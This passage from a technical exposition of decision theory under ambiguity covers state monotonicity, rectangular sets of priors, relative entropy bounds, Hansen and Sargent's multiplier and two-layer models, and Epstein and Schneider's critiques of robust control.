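where V₁ is next period's uncertain utility and the rule I turns it into a single number. They add one further condition, state monotonicity: if a plan provides a better stream of consumption than another in every state, the person prefers it.

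The condition seems harmless, but it has a strong consequence. Take a plan with certain consumption until date 1 and an uncertain utility X at date 2. Reduce utility at date 1 by βk and raise it at date 2 by k in every state. Total discounted utility stays the same in every state, so the person must be indifferent. The recursion then requires

u₁ + β I(X) = u₁ − βk + β I(X + k),

where u₁ is utility at date 1, and therefore I(X + k) = I(X) + k. Adding the same amount of utility in every state raises the plan's value by exactly that amount. Marinacci and colleagues call this constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

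The result excludes people who mind ambiguity less as they become better off. Suppose a person considers two probability laws equally likely, and a plan has an expected utility of 10 under one and 20 under the other. A smooth ambiguity model with a logarithmic function values the plan at the geometric mean, about 14.1, which leaves a gap of 0.9 below the average. Adding 100 units of utility to every outcome shrinks the gap to 0.1. Under state monotonicity, the only smooth models that remain have an exponential function, which keeps the gap the same at both levels.

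Savochkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for smooth preferences over payoffs at the end of a two-stage problem. Under some technical conditions, dynamic consistency and consequentialism require an exponential function unless one of the two stages is free of ambiguity. Marinacci and colleagues find no such restriction for final payoffs in general, so the restriction here comes from the smooth model itself.

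The maxmin rule already satisfies the condition, because adding k to a payoff adds k to its expectation under every prior. With the standard aggregator, Chen and Epstein's deduction κ|σ| likewise depends on how strongly utility responds to shocks and not on its level. If a person is also averse to ambiguity in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, Marinacci and colleagues show that the value must take the variational form

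I(X) = min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + cost(Q) ).

The maxmin rule is the special case in which priors in the set carry no penalty and all others carry an infinite one. A theorist can therefore replace the sharp boundary of the set with a gradual penalty and keep both recursion and state monotonicity. To let ambiguity aversion vary with the level of utility, the theorist has to weaken state monotonicity. Marinacci and colleagues show that utility can still be recursive in this case, but it can no longer be represented as a single calculation, made at the start, over the whole stream of consumption.

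## Does rectangularity add beliefs that nobody holds?

Making a set of priors rectangular usually adds priors, some of which the decision maker may find absurd, like the one that puts 50 red balls in the three-colour urn. Hansen and Sargent (2022) argue that the problem is far worse for someone who suspects that all of their models are slightly wrong. The rectangular hull then contains almost every probability law, and the person becomes implausibly cautious.

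### Admissible plans and believable priors

Statisticians call a plan admissible if no other plan does at least as well under every probability law the person considers possible and better under at least one. An inadmissible plan is hard to defend, because the person can find a better one without knowing which law is right.

The rectangular hull can lead to inadmissible choices. The earlier two-year contract pays the change in W over the first year minus the change over the second, and the investor is sure that θ is constant and lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the contract also pays a fixed 0.3. Its expected payoff is then 0.3 under every law the investor considers possible. But the hull also allows θ to be 0.2 in the first year and −0.2 in the second, which lowers the expected payoff to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A risk-neutral investor who uses the hull therefore rejects the contract, although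 accepting it is better under every constant θ.

An investor who applies the maxmin rule only to the constant drifts accepts the contract but is again dynamically inconsistent. The investor in this example must therefore give up either admissibility or dynamic consistency.

Bayesians avoid inadmissible plans almost automatically. If a plan is the only one that maximises expected utility under some weighted average of the possible laws, it is admissible. Any plan that did at least as well under every law would also do at least as well on average, so it would be the same plan. This argument often extends to the maxmin rule because, under the conditions of the minimax theorem, a plan that maximises the lowest expected utility is also best for a Bayesian who holds the worst-case prior.

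The statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952 that a minimax plan is reasonable if and only if the worst-case prior is reasonable given what the person believes. The investor's refusal of the contract fails this test because the worst-case prior has a drift that changes after a year, and the investor is sure that the drift is constant.

Applying Good's test means asking whether the worst-case prior is one of the priors worth taking seriously; it need not be the person's only belief. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes a statistician who must say which of two models produced the data. If a correct answer is equally valuable in both cases, the worst-case prior gives each model a probability of 0.5. If correctly identifying the second model is worth only half as much, the worst-case prior gives that model 0.78. Because the prior changes with the stakes, it cannot be a belief that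 the statistician held beforehand, but the statistician can still apply Good's test to it.

### Relative entropy

To describe a person who suspects that a model is slightly wrong, Hansen and Sargent use relative entropy, the measure of statistical distance mentioned earlier. For a prior Q and the reference measure P, its general definition is

R(Q) = E_Q[ log(dQ/dP) ],

the average amount by which the data favour Q over P, on a logarithmic scale, when Q is right. It is zero if the two measures are the same and positive otherwise. For one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, compared with a fair coin, it is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02.

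In the Chen–Epstein setting, dQ/dP is the density z_T, whose logarithm follows

d log z = −θ · dW − ½|θ|² dt.

Girsanov's theorem lets us replace dW with dW^Q − θ dt, which gives

d log z = −θ · dW^Q + ½|θ|² dt.

If relative entropy is finite, the first term on the right averages to zero under Q, which leaves the earlier formula:

R(Q) = ½ E_Q[ ∫₀ᵀ |θ_s|² ds ].

A constant θ of 0.2 adds 0.02 to the relative entropy each year. Such a drift is hard to detect, because a century of observing W distinguishes it from zero drift about as well as 100 tosses distinguish a coin with a 60% chance of heads from a fair one.

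The set of all priors whose relative entropy with respect to P is below some limit seems a natural choice for a person who suspects that P is slightly wrong. It includes many kinds of error that the person could not list in advance but, like any set defined by a limit on total doubt, it is not rectangular.

### A disaster after every announcement

Hansen and Sargent use a two-period model to show how much this set grows when we make it rectangular. Suppose the person hears one of 50 announcements at date 1, and a disaster may happen at date 2. Under P, the announcements are equally likely, and the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance after any of them. The person considers every prior with relative entropy of at most 0.05.

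Under these priors, the chance of a disaster is at most about 0.6%, so a bet that pays 1 if there is no disaster is worth about 0.994.

Relative entropy adds up over the two dates. If Q gives announcement i the probability π_i, P gives it π̂_i, and R_i is the relative entropy of what Q predicts after it, then

R(Q) = Σ π_i [ R_i + log(π_i / π̂_i) ].

By the chain rule, the weight on R_i is π_i, so a prior's extreme prediction after an announcement adds almost nothing to the total if the prior gives that announcement a very low probability.

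Take a prior under which a disaster is certain after the first announcement. Here R₁ is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Let the prior also reduce the chance of this announcement from 0.02 to 0.001, raise the chances of the others in proportion, and leave the chance of a disaster after them at one in a million. By the chain rule, its relative entropy is

0.001 × (13.8 + log 0.05) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.98),

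which is about 0.03. The prior is therefore in the set, as are 49 similar priors, one for each of the other announcements.

The rectangular hull contains a prior that combines the conditionals of these 50 priors with the announcement probabilities of P. Under this prior, a disaster is certain whatever the person hears. Its relative entropy is 13.8, more than 270 times the limit. Including it lowers the value of the bet from 0.994 to zero.

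The argument does not depend on how rare the disaster is under P. A prior that rules out an announcement completely has a relative entropy of −log(1 − π̂_i), which is about 0.02 when π̂_i = 0.02. This leaves about 0.03 of the 0.05 limit, which is enough for any finite R_i because a prior can give the announcement an arbitrarily small probability. In general, the hull puts no limit on R_i if π̂_i is below 1 − e^(−ε), where ε is the limit on total relative entropy. At ε = 0.05 this threshold is about 0.049, so with 21 or more equally likely announcements, R_i has no limit at any of them.

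With fewer announcements, the hull is less extreme. If there are ten, each with a probability of 0.1, R_i can be at most about 0.67, which is still more than 13 times the original limit. Hansen and Sargent expect the limits to disappear whenever the news is a continuous quantity, such as a price, but they do not prove this for the two-period model.

### The same argument in continuous time

Under the earlier budget for doubt, the hull was unbounded because a prior could concentrate all its doubt on rare events. Hansen and Sargent reach the same conclusion in continuous time by concentrating the doubt in short intervals. If θ is 10 during an interval of h years and zero otherwise, relative entropy is ½ × 10² × h = 50h. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a θ of 10 for about nine hours, or a θ of 100 for about five minutes.

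A rectangular set that contains all of these priors must allow such values of θ at every moment. Since h can be as small as we like, θ can take any value, even one that depends on the history so far. Hansen and Sargent prove that any rectangular set containing the priors within the limit must also contain every prior in their framework. That framework allows any law that, over finite periods, gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P.

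The maxmin rule then stops being useful, because the lowest expected payoff of any plan is its worst possible payoff. If θ may be 10 throughout a year, the chance that W rises over the year is almost zero, and larger values of θ bring it as close to zero as we like. A bet on a rise is therefore worth nothing under the rule, and so is a bet on a fall.

### What the extra priors are for

Epstein and Schneider had discussed this kind of set two decades earlier, because economists who used robust control theory had already adopted it. Robust control, a branch of engineering, looks for decisions that work well even if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the laws a person considers possible from the set of priors that represents the person's preferences. Only the second set has to reflect how the person reasons, including backward induction, which is reasoning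 backwards from the end of the problem. On this view, the rectangular hull is the smallest enlargement that allows backward induction, and nobody has to believe the priors it adds.

They also asked whether the hull of an entropy-limited set leads to choices that seem wrong, as the hull for the three-colour urn does. They could not think of any such choices, but admitted that they could not prove there were none.

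Hansen and Sargent quote this distinction but find it insufficient. Whatever we call the added priors, one of them may determine the plan, and the plan can then be inadmissible under the laws that the person considers possible. The plan then also fails Good's test, because the worst-case prior is not one of those laws.

The disaster example provides the kind of choice Epstein and Schneider were looking for. The person thinks the chance of a disaster is at most 0.6%, yet would give up almost the whole prize to insure it. The distinction between the two sets is coherent, but it does not explain why a law the person has ruled out should determine what they pay for insurance. That law is in the set only because including it makes the person's preferences dynamically consistent.

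Epstein and Schneider's other suggestion avoids the problem. A modeller can limit the relative entropy of each one-step-ahead conditional instead of the total. In continuous time, the simplest such limit is

½|θ_t|² ≤ ½q²,

which lets θ take any value of length q or less at every moment. With one Brownian motion, this is κ-ignorance with κ = q.

### Where critics accept rectangular sets

Hansen and Sargent themselves use the Chen–Epstein construction for models whose parameters may change over time. Suppose a person thinks that the coefficients of a growth model stay within some region but may move within it at any moment, and has no theory of how they move. Any path of coefficients within the region is then possible. These beliefs already make the set of priors rectangular, so nobody has to add priors to it, and the worst-case prior can pass Good's test.

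The same is true of a forecaster who averages several models with weights that may change over time. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano use such averages because they suspect that every model in the pool is wrong. Their weights are not Bayesian probabilities of the models, so the weights need not concentrate on one model as data accumulate. A person who allows any path of weights has a rectangular set, but to pass Good's test, that person must also find the averages plausible.

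Hansen and Sargent also show how to limit relative entropy locally when the permitted drift should depend on the state of the economy. They choose a function ρ of the current state as an allowance for future relative entropy, discounted at the rate β. At every moment, θ must satisfy

½|θ_t|² + (expected rate of change of ρ under Q) ≤ βρ.

This keeps total discounted relative entropy from the present onwards below ρ. It also gives a rectangular set, because the allowance depends on the current state and not on how much relative entropy the prior has already used.

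Chen and Epstein require one bounded region to contain every Θ_t, which would exclude some models. In Hansen and Sargent's illustration, consumption growth depends on a slow-moving variable that reverts to its average at a rate of 0.014. If the true rate is 0.010, the error in the drift is 0.004 times the variable's distance from its average. This error can become arbitrarily large, so no fixed bound on θ covers it.

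Letting the set depend on the state also changes the theory's predictions about prices. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, describe an investor who fears that growth will recover slowly when it is low and fall back quickly when it is high. The extra return this investor demands for ambiguity therefore varies over time, whereas under κ-ignorance with steady growth it is constant. Epstein and Schneider had given a discrete-time example in which a person fears that bad times will last longer than good ones.

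Whether rectangularity adds beliefs that nobody holds therefore depends on the person's initial set of priors. Rectangularity adds nothing if the person already believes that drifts can change freely within their limits. If the person is sure that the drift is constant, it adds priors that they reject but keeps the same limits on drift. It removes all limits only if the person starts with a limit on total relative entropy.

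### A penalty in place of a boundary

A person who fears errors of every kind can also keep all the priors and penalise the distant ones. The multiplier model, which Hansen and Sargent developed from robust control, values a payoff X in units of utility by

V = min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + ξR(Q) ).

A small ξ makes distant priors cheap and the person cautious. As ξ grows, V approaches the expected value under P. The minimum has a simple form:

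V = −ξ log E[ e^(−X/ξ) ],

where E is the expectation under P. With ξ = 0.1, the bet that the disaster does not happen is worth about 0.998, and the worst-case prior gives the disaster a chance of about 2%.

This value is the same whether we calculate it at the start or work backwards from each announcement. By the chain rule, the total penalty is the penalty for the announcement probabilities plus the average penalty for what follows. The minimisation after one announcement therefore does not affect the minimisation after another. Under a limit on total relative entropy, the two minimisations are linked because both count towards the same limit of 0.05.

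Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2006, found which penalties have this property. They imagine Nature as an opponent who chooses a prior to hurt the decision maker but incurs a penalty that depends on the prior. Nature can choose the whole prior at the start, or begin with a prior that has the same one-step-ahead probabilities and a smaller penalty, then incur a further penalty to change the rest later. Preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the penalty for choosing the whole prior at the start equals the lowest expected total penalty for choosing it in steps. If every prior's penalty is either zero or infinite, this "no-gain condition" is rectangularity.

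Relative entropy satisfies the condition if its weight grows by a factor of 1/β each period. Hansen and Sargent keep the weight constant by discounting relative entropy itself. A penalty on the whole prior based on squared differences in probability does not satisfy the condition. This penalty leads to the mean–variance preferences familiar from finance. However, Maccheroni and colleagues show that a modeller can apply almost any penalty to the next step alone and build a consistent total penalty by working backwards, much as one builds a rectangular set from one-step beliefs.

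### Two deductions from utility

Hansen and Sargent combine the penalty with a Chen–Epstein set of what they call structured models, the models that the person has reasons to take seriously. The person suspects that all of these models are wrong, and so also considers unstructured models, whose only justification is that they are statistically close to a structured one.

Let r be the drift change of a structured model, so that r lies in Θ_t, and let θ be the drift change that the person finally uses. Moving from r to θ incurs a penalty of ½ξ|θ − r|² per unit of time. The deduction from utility is therefore the largest value of

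θ · σ − ½ξ|θ − r|².

For a given r, this is largest at θ = r + σ/ξ, where it equals r · σ + |σ|²/(2ξ). Choosing the worst r as well gives

dV = [ −f(c, V) + max over r in Θ_t of r · σ + |σ|²/(2ξ) ] dt + σ · dW.

Under κ-ignorance with one Brownian motion, the deduction for ambiguity about which structured model is right is κ|σ|, and the deduction for the fear that none of them is right is σ²/(2ξ).

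In the ten-year example, consumption is 20 + W_t, κ is 0.2 and σ_t is 10 − t. With ξ = 50, utility at the start is

200 − 10 − 3.3 = 186.7.

The worst-case θ starts at 0.4. Of this, a constant 0.2 comes from the structured set, and the other 0.2 is σ/ξ, which falls to zero over the ten years. The person can apply Good's test to the structured part because it belongs to a set they believe in.

The unstructured part adds relative entropy of only 0.067 over the whole period, so a statistician trying to tell the two laws apart would be wrong about 43% of the time. It also guarantees the plan an expected utility of at least 183.3 under any law whose relative entropy from the structured set is at most 0.067.

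The two deductions affect small exposures differently. If consumption is 20 + xW_t, the deduction for ambiguity is 10|x| and the deduction for misspecification is 3.3x². Suppose each unit of x adds 5 units of utility before any deduction. A person facing only the first deduction chooses x = 0, while one facing only the second chooses a positive exposure, x = 0.75, because a squared deduction is negligible when x is small. The kink that can keep an investor out of the market therefore comes from the structured set, not the penalty.

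The penalty also looks like ordinary risk aversion, since Duffie and Epstein's deduction for risk is proportional to |σ|². With a single structured model, someone who sees only choices that depend on W cannot tell whether a person fears misspecification or is more averse to risk.

### Events that never happened

Some versions of robust control keep a limit on total relative entropy and achieve consistency by changing the limit over time. The person chooses the best plan at the start and finds its worst-case prior Q*. At each later date, the new limit is the relative entropy of Q* from that point on. Epstein and Schneider object that the person's choices can then depend on what would have happened in events that did not occur.

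Suppose everyone knows a coin is fair. A plan pays the change in W over the following year after heads, and that change multiplied by *a* after tails. Total relative entropy cannot exceed 0.02.

If a = 1, the worst-case θ is 0.2 after either result. If a = 2, more is at stake after tails, so the worst-case θ is about 0.253 after tails and only 0.126 after heads. Once the coin lands heads, the person holds the same claim in both cases, but it is worth −0.2 if a was 1 and −0.126 if a was 2. The person would therefore pay 0.15 to be rid of it only if a was 1, although a no longer affects anything that can happen.

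Epstein and Schneider make the same point with a consumer who saves. They change the price of consumption in one event and adjust initial wealth so that the consumer has the same amount left after the first period. If the event does not occur, the consumer faces the same prices and has the same wealth as without the change, yet consumes differently. The model excludes habits, so they cannot explain the difference.

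Defenders of robust control replied that this dependence does little harm in economic applications. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the plan and the other chooses a probability law to make it perform badly. They find that the decision rule is the same whether both players commit at the start or choose as time passes, so the person has no reason to abandon the plan.

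In the coin example with a = 2, a person with a penalty of ξ = 7.9 arrives at the same θ after each result as the person with the limit. The penalty makes this person's preferences dynamically consistent, so the plan is still the best one after the toss.

Epstein and Schneider accept that the chosen plan survives but do not think this is enough. A Bayesian who believes Q* would choose the same plan, so a theory of ambiguity must also explain how behaviour changes between problems. When a rises from 1 to 2, a person with a fixed limit on total relative entropy behaves as if ξ had risen from 5 to 7.9. A person with a fixed penalty of ξ = 5 uses θ = 0.2 after heads for any a. The objection therefore holds against the fixed limit but not against the fixed penalty.

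### Fear that every model is wrong

Hansen and Sargent justified their two-layer model mainly by showing that it avoids the problems with rectangular hulls. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a general version from axioms about preference. They take the set 𝒬 of structured models as given, such as the climate models available to a government, and value a payoff X by

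V = min over p of ( E_p[X] + min over q in 𝒬 of c(p, q) ).

Here p is any probability law, and c(p, q) measures its distance from the structured model q. When c is ξ times relative entropy, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule without the time dimension. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

They describe the person with two rankings. The first contains only comparisons the person can justify, so it may leave many pairs of plans unranked. It places one plan above another if the first plan does better under every structured model, allowing for errors in that model. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it must rank every pair. It respects every justified comparison and favours a sure payoff over an uncertain one unless the person can justify preferring the uncertain one. These requirements, with some conditions on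 how the rankings use 𝒬, lead to the formula.

The formula reduces to maxmin over the structured models when every law except those models and their mixtures has an infinite penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that this must happen if the person's preferences satisfy certainty independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler used to derive the maxmin rule. They conclude that someone who applies maxmin to a set of models is averse to not knowing which model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

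A small example shows how the axiom excludes this fear. Suppose a bet pays 1 and wins with probability 0.4 under one model and 0.6 under another. Maxmin values it at 0.4. With a relative entropy penalty of ξ = 5, the bet is worth about 0.376, so a person with these preferences would rather have a sure 0.38. If we halve all the payoffs, the bet is worth 0.194, and the same person prefers it to a sure 0.19. Certainty independence does not allow this reversal, although the reversal is reasonable for someone who thinks model errors matter more when the stakes are high.

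If we read a Chen–Epstein set as a list of models, this result means that the investor may doubt at every moment which drift is right, but trusts the limits on drift completely. If we read the set only as a representation of preferences, as Epstein and Schneider do, it may already include some allowance for error, so the result does not show that the investor trusts any particular list of models.

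Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute about consistency. In their investment example, the investor commits to a whole plan at the start, and they say they chose this setting to avoid questions of dynamic consistency.
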